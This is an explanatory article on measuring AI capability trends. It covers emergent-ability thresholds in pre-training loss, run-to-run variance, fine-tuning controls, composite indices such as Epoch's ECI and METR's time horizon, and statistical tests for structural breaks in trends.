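Size and compute are imperfect measures of how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more text can beat a larger one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore looked for thresholds in pre-training loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, testing them about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. All the models had the same design, training text and tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens).

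On twelve English and Chinese benchmarks, models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. When the researchers plotted scores against compute instead, models of different sizes no longer followed a single curve on most tasks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

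MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of a score from guessing is under 0.4 percentage points. A gain of 2 points would have been visible, so the flat stretch on MMLU is not a result of having too few questions. On C-Eval, which has 1,346 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points.

The threshold also remained when Du and colleagues scored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability of the correct answer or by the Brier score. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but without the models learning to answer the questions. A model that always gives four options a probability of 0.25 each scores $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$, where lower is better. A model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5 if each option is correct equally often, so moving from certainty to even guessing halves the score without any knowledge of the questions. In the experiment, models did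 no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Du and colleagues suspect that something similar happened on the LaMDA tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had made jumps disappear. In Du and colleagues' reconstruction of the Brier scores for those tasks, only the largest model beat guessing.

A threshold in loss also implies one in size. If loss falls with the number of parameters as $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^\alpha$, for a fixed amount of training text, a loss threshold $\eta$ corresponds to

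$$N^* = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

This conversion magnifies errors. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, overestimating the gap between $\eta$ and $L_\infty$ by about 11% makes the predicted size nearly three times too small.

The value 2.2 has no general meaning, because loss depends on the training text and the tokeniser, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found that changing the training data substantially shifted the relationship between losses on different datasets, while changing the tokeniser or architecture had little effect. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, that differ only in training text. Even with loss measured on the same held-out web text, the second version began to improve on both MMLU and CommonsenseQA at a higher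 loss than the first. This is strong evidence against a single loss threshold that holds for every model.

It is also unclear how precisely anyone has located these thresholds. Du and colleagues give no error interval around 2.2, and *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies its thresholds manually. That paper also groups questions by difficulty and finds U-shaped trends in some groups and inverted-U trends in others. Opposite trends can cancel out, so the average can stay flat while performance within the groups changes.

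*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) offers a partial explanation for sudden rises on multiple-choice tests. On six BIG-bench tasks with high breakthroughness, a measure of how suddenly performance improves with scale, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity, the exponential of the loss, fell below 8. This happened as the models' probabilities for correct and incorrect options diverged. A model can assign higher probabilities to all the options without getting better at choosing between them. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to a loss of 2.08, which is close to 2.2, but the two figures come from models trained on different text, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

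### One training run per size

Developers usually train one model at each size, but a second run with a different random seed, which sets the starting parameters and data order, might give a different result. The invented example below shows how training one model per size can create a jump in scores. Each run either succeeds and scores 80 or fails and scores 5, and the chance of success rises steadily with size.

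| Model size | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Average over many runs | 12.5 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| One possible set of single runs | 5 | 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The average rises in a straight line. But with one run per size, there is a 57% chance of a single jump from 5 to 80, and a 41% chance of a curve that goes both up and down. If a second developer repeated the experiment, the jump could easily appear at another size.

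In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers. They trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a cluster of successes and a cluster of failures. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. Depending on the seed, scores across the same sizes could rise in a nearly straight line or jump sharply.

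When the researchers varied the network's depth, they found a threshold at three layers, where highly successful runs first appeared. Most runs didn't succeed until the network was considerably deeper, so a developer who did only one run per size would probably have missed the successes at smaller sizes and set the minimum size too high.

To test larger models without training them from scratch, the team made 80 copies of Alibaba's 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, randomly reset the last layer of each, and trained them further. When MMLU-style questions made up 5% of the training data, nearly all the copies scored close to zero. At 10% they split into two clusters, and above 20% they all scored at or above the level expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently reached that level at 10%.

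The researchers checked the clusters with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. The test rejected a single peak with p < 0.001, even when they measured loss instead of accuracy. But the low cluster consisted of models that failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the split doesn't show that models gain knowledge suddenly. The copies also shared most of their original training, so independent runs might vary more or less than these did. Dozens of full runs at frontier scale would be extremely expensive, so a published jump from one large model usually can't rule out variation between runs as the explanation.

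### Sharp steps inside a smooth total

Gradual changes can produce a sharp jump, and sharp steps can also add up to a smooth curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues propose that networks learn separate skills, which they call quanta, starting with those that are most often useful for predicting text. Suppose the $k$-th skill's share of all uses is proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, and learning any skill saves the same amount of loss per use. After a network has learned $n$ skills, the loss it could still remove is proportional to

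$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss also falls as a power law in model size. With $\alpha = 1$, the hundredth skill accounts for about 0.006% of all uses, so learning it barely changes the total loss. A test that needs only this skill would still go from chance to full marks. Michaud's team trained small networks on many parity puzzles (working out whether a count is odd or even). The networks learned individual puzzles abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

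Many sharp thresholds could add up to a smooth loss curve, but so could gradually improving skills, so a smooth curve isn't evidence for thresholds. To find individual steps, researchers can save copies of one model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, then test each copy and look for the interval in which the score changes fastest. This is difficult when checkpoints are far apart. For example, a transition that takes 5 billion tokens would look instantaneous in Du and colleagues' data.

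A change inside the network at the same time as a sudden gain in capability strengthens the case for a real transition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue patterns from earlier in the text, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The heads formed during a short period early in training, when the loss curve also had a visible bump and the models quickly became better at using earlier text.

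The timing of a transition can depend heavily on the test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a model's knowledge of facts in several formats at different points in training. The model became competent at completing sentences after 70,000 training steps, open questions after 85,000 and ordinary multiple choice after 99,000. It became competent at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000 steps, more than twelve times as many as for completing sentences, and at verifying statements during a still later stage of training.

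Theories that predict where a transition will occur are easier to test than theories that predict only that one will occur. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) studies transformers that learn an artificial language in which objects have various properties. For some measures, the paper's theory predicts that the transition point will grow roughly as the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should roughly double it. Most published claims about language models don't include predictions this specific.

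### Fine-tuning as a control

If a threshold marks the size at which a model can first perform a task, a little extra training on that task should not move the threshold far. Researchers can check this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of the task.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy $A$ with a hinge in pre-training compute $C$:

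$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here $r$ is the chance score, $c_e$ is the threshold and $\epsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ measures the newer models' advantage at equal compute. The advantage was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing it on MMLU, and on about 600,000 maths problems before testing it on GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Fine-tuning only the older models recreated a gap of similar size, which supports the explanation that newer models had been trained more on tasks like these.

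As the amount of fine-tuning increased, the thresholds faded and accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes. This happened even on MMLU, where changing the metric had not removed the threshold. A plot that mixes models with different amounts of such training can therefore show a jump caused by those differences rather than by size. But fine-tuning on 600,000 maths problems may teach a small model a great deal, so the result shows that small models could acquire the ability without showing that they had it beforehand.

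Snell and colleagues used the shift itself to forecast thresholds. They worked with OpenLLaMA checkpoints at 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and fitted a hinge in pre-training loss. Fine-tuning moved the threshold to weaker models, and more examples moved it further. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, they described the threshold as

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants to fit. They estimated these from the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were at or near chance without fine-tuning. Then they extrapolated $D$ down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 units of loss of the one they later estimated from all three sizes.

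When the researchers withheld the stronger checkpoints, they could still predict the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K from models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On the other two benchmarks, they needed models with about half that compute. One GSM8K forecast failed even though forecasts from both weaker and stronger checkpoints succeeded. They also compared versions of the formula on these same four benchmarks, so its accuracy on new tasks may be lower. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems on APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The researchers predicted a threshold there at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion.

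It remains unknown whether fine-tuning reveals an ability that a model already has or speeds up learning it, and Snell and colleagues leave the question open. Their method can be useful for forecasting either way, but the difference matters for safety tests. If the ability is already there, a developer who sees a chance-level score may be releasing a model whose ability users can unlock by fine-tuning it on a few hundred examples.

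### How many models a claim rests on

Thresholds are only one of several departures from regular scaling. In Lourie and colleagues' study, 18 of 46 tasks scaled regularly. If those 46 tasks were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true share of regular tasks would be about 26% to 54%. The irregular tasks did not all show sudden rises, so failing a test for regular scaling is not evidence of a threshold.

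An elaborate test can rest on little data. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used AI judges to score emotional-support conversations with 49 models from eight families. They accept "strong emergence" only if three methods all detect it at p < 0.01: a broken scaling law, an algorithm that divides a series into segments, and a search for an elbow in a smooth curve. All three methods use the same scores, though, so an unusual model can skew all three results.

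The 49 models form 34 rows in the analysis, or about four per family. A broken law with one break has six constants, so a separate fit for a typical family would have more constants than data points. Pooling the families would provide more points but would also mix differences in size with differences in training.

The paper's most prominent break rests on just two models. Between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, while the average over nine behaviours fell by only 0.32. The researchers calculated uncertainty by resampling conversation scenarios. This can show that the two models really behaved differently, but it can't show that a longer trend broke, because it adds no models before or after the break. The break is also not a threshold in size, because the two models come from different generations and the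 researchers attribute changes in this behaviour to model generation instead of scale. When instructed to listen rather than solve problems, GPT-5 scored 3.46 points higher, above GPT-4.1's usual level, so it could still hold back advice.

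## How composite scales shape the trend

A single benchmark can track AI progress for only a few years before the best models score close to the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models can't get much above 93% without cheating. Scores flattened after 2023 because they were near this ceiling, not because AI progress had nearly stopped. Very hard benchmarks can't distinguish between weak models, which all score zero. To measure long trends, researchers therefore combine many tests of different difficulty into one scale, and how they combine them can add a bend to the trend or remove one.

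### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method behind the ECI comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They model the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope $\alpha_b$ controls how quickly scores rise as capability grows. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% if its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 95% if it is three. The first unit therefore raises the score by 23 percentage points, but the third raises it by only 7.

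The fit estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without release dates or compute figures. The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. It included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, to make sure that the benchmarks overlapped.

Models tested on more than one benchmark link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so A and that benchmark sit at the same point, which we can call 0. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 12% on the hard one, which puts B at 2 and the hard benchmark at 4. Model C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so C is also at 4. The method therefore places A and C 4 units apart, even though they were not tested on any of the same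 benchmarks.

That distance depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, B's 12% would put B only 1 unit below it, and C would be at 3. One shared model isn't enough to estimate the slope, so the fit needs several models with scores on both benchmarks. The newest benchmarks are the hardest to place because nearly all models score low on them, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates their difficulty.

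The scale's origin and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the differences between capabilities and difficulties stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every benchmark's slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The paper fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, according to Epoch AI. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. But changing the origin or unit doesn't change the ratio between two slopes of the trend, so it doesn't affect a claim that progress doubled in speed.

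Scores can also change without anyone retesting a model, because each new result leads to a new joint fit. Epoch AI counted 41 benchmarks in the index by mid-2026. How its compilers divide up the tests also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight without any new measurement.

### METR's time horizon

METR starts from how long people take. It pays software, machine-learning and cybersecurity professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes in one hour and four hours make a two-hour task. Where there is no successful attempt, it generally uses an expert's estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR (2026), in a review of its modelling assumptions, gives the curve that it fits to the results:

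$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_a(\log h_a - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $\beta_a$ controls how quickly model $a$'s success rate falls on longer tasks, and $h_a$ is the model's 50% time horizon. When $t = h_a$, the term in brackets is zero, so the predicted success rate is 50%.

METR's equation has the same form as the ECI equation, with $\log h$ as capability and $\log t$ as difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take humans, while Epoch infers it from AI results. METR also fits a slope for each model, while Epoch fits one for each benchmark. Using human time gives the horizon a natural unit, which the ECI lacks.

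When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days (95% interval 129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The new estimates were lower for older models and higher for recent ones. The horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time calculated from these two models alone falls from about 188 to 148 days. METR also moved to new testing software, but this had little effect. On the new tasks, o3's horizon was 116 minutes under the old software and 119 under the new. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no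 rigid rule for choosing them.

When METR combined the new estimates with the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the long-run doubling time barely changed, at 196 days. The revision therefore made the recent part of the trend steeper but barely changed the average rate since 2019, which makes a bend look more likely.

### At the ceiling of the task suite

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could do some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task, which takes people about 30 hours. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about sixteen months of progress at the post-2023 rate.

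The interval is so wide because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 reliably fails. METR's fitted curve puts the model's success rate on 30-hour tasks at roughly 37%, so the data don't show where that rate drops close to zero. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate, which was then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours. The table shows how other defensible choices, and one artificial change to the data, affect the later 12-hour estimate.

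| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Oddly, the horizon falls by three hours if the model gets a perfect record on short tasks. A logistic curve steep enough to match the results on long tasks predicts near-certain success on very short ones, so a few failures there make it fit poorly. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter length.

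The correction for task lengths deals with a different bias. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of models near the ceiling. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The estimated effect is very uncertain, but it was very small for models before Opus 4.5.

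An error in the horizons changes the slope of the trend only if it affects some models more than others. If every human time were double its true value, all the horizons would double and the line on a log axis would move up without changing slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The slope could still change if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that has not been tested. People had also completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the times for the rest are estimates. If those estimates are systematically off, they could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, a concern that METR (2026) credits to its researcher Tom Cunningham.

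METR also found a mistake in its own fit, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones. Removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the mistake had exaggerated recent progress.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of METR's task suite. Its time horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable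 Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement. For example, they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Adding harder tasks makes it possible to measure more capable models, but it can also change what the scale measures.

### A straight line on one scale, a bend on another

Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the models' scores rise steadily on scale A. Scale B is identical to scale A up to 130, but every point above that counts double.

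| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Scale B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |

Both scales rank the models in the same order. The rate of progress is constant on scale A, but on scale B it doubles after the fourth release. A structural break test would correctly report a break on scale B and none on scale A.

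Benchmark scores are of limited help in choosing between the two scales. For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1 on scale A, the last three models should score 27%, 50% and 73% on it. If the same benchmark has a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.05 on scale B, the predicted scores are the same, because the lower slope offsets the wider gaps between the models' capabilities.

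Only scores that link the two parts of the scale can distinguish scale A from scale B. On an older benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and a slope of 0.1 on both scales, the fifth model should score 88% under scale A and 95% under scale B. The typical error in Ho and colleagues' cross-validation was about 10 percentage points, so one such result would be weak evidence for either scale. Many results together might settle the question, but developers often stop reporting a benchmark once it saturates, and errors in the answer key can keep scores below 95% whichever scale is right.

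Even this evidence depends on assuming that all benchmarks have the same logistic shape. If each benchmark can have its own curve, any rescaling that preserves the order of the models fits equally well, as long as the curves change to match.

### Can two indexes share one artefact?

Critics of both indexes argued in 2026 that general capability has no single correct scale. If every hour of time horizon counts as an equal unit of capability, the step from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined. Few people believe that, but using a logarithmic scale to avoid it is also a choice. Thermometers once posed a similar problem because different liquids expand unevenly. Physicists eventually had a theory of heat to choose between them, but nobody has a comparable theory of capability.

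The critics also doubt that agreement between the ECI and time horizons confirms an acceleration in 2024. New benchmarks from around that time focused on maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as developers introduced models trained to reason at length. For example, if models steadily gain 2 points a year in knowledge and 6 in reasoning, an index that gives knowledge three-quarters of the weight rises by 3 points a year. If the harder tests at the top of the scale reverse those weights, the index rises by 5 points a year, even though progress in each skill has not sped up.

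METR's suite also combines different kinds of task. Its shortest tasks are single actions, such as answering a question about a programming language, while the longer ones need many steps. As with exact match on long answers, a small improvement on each step can produce a large improvement on the whole task, so progress could appear to speed up as models move from short tasks to long ones. Both measures moved towards multi-step work as models improved, so this artifact could produce the same bend in both.

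This explanation is plausible but unproven. Even if it is correct, the bend may not be a distortion, because multi-step reasoning could be what distinguishes the most capable models. An analyst could test the explanation by scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model and checking whether the bend remains.

Tests under other assumptions also give the indexes some support. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance compared with 86.4% for the S-curve. Changing the anchor benchmark barely moved the estimates. When they randomly dropped benchmarks, the median rate of frontier progress was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 with the full set. These checks make it unlikely that the overall rise or the broad order of models is just a product of the method. They are weaker evidence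 that a bend is real, because a bend depends on the spacing between models, and the comparison of the two curves tested how well each fitted the scores, not whether the trend changes slope.

For time horizons, Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the shape of the scale by using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI systems. Their estimates predicted results better than METR's in cross-validation. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. GPT-4's horizon was near the low end of this flat stretch in March 2023, and by December 2024 OpenAI's o1 was past it, at about 40 minutes. Between those dates, steady improvement in the models would have made horizons grow unusually fast. But growth should then have slowed again, so the flat stretch can't explain fast growth that continued beyond 30 minutes.

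Predicting an outside measure is a stronger check than fitting the same scores again. Across models with both an ECI score and a METR time horizon, the ECI explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75% by itself, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The ECI clearly carries information beyond its own tests, and the correlation limits how far one scale can be warped without the other. It can't rule out a warp common to both, because time horizons also come from test tasks with automatic scoring. The evidence from job prices, a measure further from benchmarks, is less encouraging. METR notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success rates on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. Price should roughly track the hours of work involved,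 and METR has no explanation for the result.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic introduced its own variant, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model). It fits Epoch's equation to different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models have been tested on both the internal and public benchmarks, so the two sets of results are only weakly linked, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's.

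The mix of benchmarks matters particularly for Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that they score higher on a software-only version of the ECI than on the general index, and lower on a maths-only version. The maths gap may be closing, and is within 1 point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. An index with a lot of maths could therefore show Claude improving faster than an index built mainly from coding tests.

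Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are below Mythos Preview's level, so its score has wide error bars. Anthropic computed these by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars therefore show how much the score varies when some of these benchmarks are dropped, but not how much it would change if Anthropic tracked different ones. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty.

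The first AECI release also used the wrong anchor, giving the score of 130 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 instead of the June original, as *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* points out. In the 2025 paper's estimates, the two models differ by 0.16 units, or about 4 points on the public scale. Anthropic corrected the anchor with its next model, Opus 4.7. The same article found that AECI scores explained over 99% of the variance in the log horizons of the Claude models METR had measured, and used those scores to predict a horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours contains that prediction, but it is wide enough to have contained a prediction of 10 hours too.

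## How to test a trend for a break at an unknown date

After choosing a scale, an analyst checks whether the scores follow one straight line. The standard tests compare one line with two, and they differ mainly in how they handle the date of the change.

### A known date

The economist Gregory Chow's test of 1960 covers the simpler case of a known date. The analyst fits one line to all $n$ scores and adds up the squared residuals, which gives $RSS_0$. Fitting separate lines before and after the date gives a smaller sum, $RSS_1$. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce:

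$$F = \frac{(RSS_0 - RSS_1)/k}{RSS_1/(n-2k)}$$

Here $k = 2$ is the number of coefficients in each line (height and slope). The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the noise that remains.

Suppose ten releases score 10, 13, 13, 17, 18, 19, 25, 27, 33 and 35, and the developer had announced beforehand that the seventh would use a new training method. A single line fitted to all ten scores leaves an $RSS_0$ of 28.8. Fitting separate lines to the first six and the last four leaves an $RSS_1$ of 6.7, with slopes of 1.8 and 3.6 points per release. This gives $F = (22.1/2)/(6.7/6)$, or about 9.9. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, $F$ exceeds 5.14 in only 5% of series without a break and reaches 9.9 in 1.3%.

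The test allows both the height and the slope of the trend to change at the break. In this series, the second line starts 3.2 points above the first line's forecast for the seventh release and is also steeper.

### A date chosen from the data

The figure of 1.3% holds only if the analyst chose the break date independently of the data. Hansen (1992) gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists picked that date because they had seen output slow afterwards, so they can't use the ordinary Chow test to check whether the shock mattered. The same applies to an analyst who tests the release date of a famous AI model after noticing that the curve bends there.

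In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed testing every possible break date and keeping the largest test statistic. The table shows this test for the ten releases, with at least three scores on each side of each candidate break.

| Last release before the break | $RSS_1$ | $F$ | Probability of this date, given one break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.1 | 2.4 | 4% |
| 4 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 14% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 28% |
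| 6 | 6.7 | 9.9 | 45% |
| 7 | 13.1 | 3.6 | 8% |

The largest of five $F$-statistics tends to be higher than one computed at a date fixed in advance. If there is no break and each statistic has a 1.3% chance of reaching 9.9, the chance that at least one does could be as high as 6%. The true figure is lower because neighbouring dates split the data in nearly the same way, but an ordinary $F$ table can't show whether it is below 5%.

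Analysts rarely used Quandt's test for three decades, because nobody had worked out how large the maximum should be when there is no break. Standard theory assumes that every parameter has a meaning under the null hypothesis, but a series without a break has no break date. Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, derived the maximum's distribution in large samples. The resulting sup-F test ("sup" for supremum, here the largest value) computes $F$ at every candidate date and compares the largest with this distribution, which accounts for the search across dates.

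The scan leaves out dates near either end, where one of the lines would rest on very few scores. Hansen (2012), in the lectures *Structural Breaks*, recommends excluding break dates in the first and last 15% of the series. This gives the test low power to detect recent breaks, which matter most to forecasters.

Allowing for the scan raises the threshold for significance. With seven coefficients, the test statistic has to exceed 26.7 to be significant at the 1% level, compared with 18.5 for a date known in advance. In a corrigendum of the same title, Andrews (2003) reported that the published thresholds for eight coefficients had been too low, so a nominal 5% test could have a false positive rate of 8.4%.

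### Why a trend needs its own null distribution

Andrews's distribution assumes that the explanatory variables are stationary, meaning that they fluctuate around a constant average. Release dates aren't stationary, because they only increase. The scores at the two ends of a line have the most influence on its slope, so moving the split changes the precision of each slope differently than it would with a stationary variable. This changes the correlation between the $F$-statistics at neighbouring dates, and therefore how large their maximum tends to be. Vogelsang (1997), in *Wald-Type Tests for Detecting Breaks in the Trend Function*, extended the theory to trends.

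Such tables rely on large-sample theory, but an AI series may have only fifteen or twenty models, released at irregular intervals. A bootstrap avoids the tables. The analyst keeps the real release dates and creates thousands of artificial series, each made of the single fitted line plus random noise that resembles the residuals, then runs the whole scan on every series. The p-value is the share of artificial series whose largest $F$ is at least as high as that of the real data.

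In an example from Hansen's lectures, a sup test with seven coefficients on quarterly US economic growth from 1960 to 2011 gave a statistic of 27. The p-value was 0.008 using the large-sample table but 0.106 using a bootstrap. Hansen concludes that with the table, the test rejects the hypothesis of no break far too often in small samples.

### Kinks, several breaks and running totals

Continuous segmented regression makes the two lines meet:

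$$y_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

A kinked line has slope $b$ before date $\tau$ and $b+c$ afterwards, with no level jump. For the ten releases, the best-fitting kink is at the sixth, where the slope rises from 1.9 to 4.0, and the squared residuals add up to 7.7. A kinked line has one coefficient fewer than two separate lines, so it can detect a pure slope change more easily. But if the true change was a level jump, the kinked line will represent the jump as faster progress, and forecasts based on that line will be too high.

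Progress may also change pace more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron's 1998 method chooses the set of break dates that minimises the total squared residuals. Trying every combination of dates quickly becomes impractical, but a series of $T$ observations contains at most $T(T+1)/2$ different segments, or 153 for 17 models. A computer can fit each segment once and then find the best way to join them.

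Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, explain that a test for one break can miss two that offset each other, such as a surge followed by a return to the old trend. They recommend first testing for no breaks against any number up to a limit, then testing whether each further break improves the fit enough. They also warn that the common shortcut of finding breaks one at a time can go wrong for a linear trend. Short AI series leave little room for these methods. With at least three models per segment, a series of 17 models can have at most five segments, and fitting a line to each would take ten coefficients.

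An analyst can also choose the number of breaks with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$BIC = n\ln(RSS/n) + p\ln n$$

A lower score is better, and $p$ should include the break date. For the ten releases, one line scores 15.2, two separate lines score 7.5, and the kinked line scores 6.6. One line is clearly the worst, but the gap between the other two is less than 1, which is too small to choose between a kink and a jump. Casini and Perron report that in simulations, sequential tests estimated the number of breaks better than criteria of this type.

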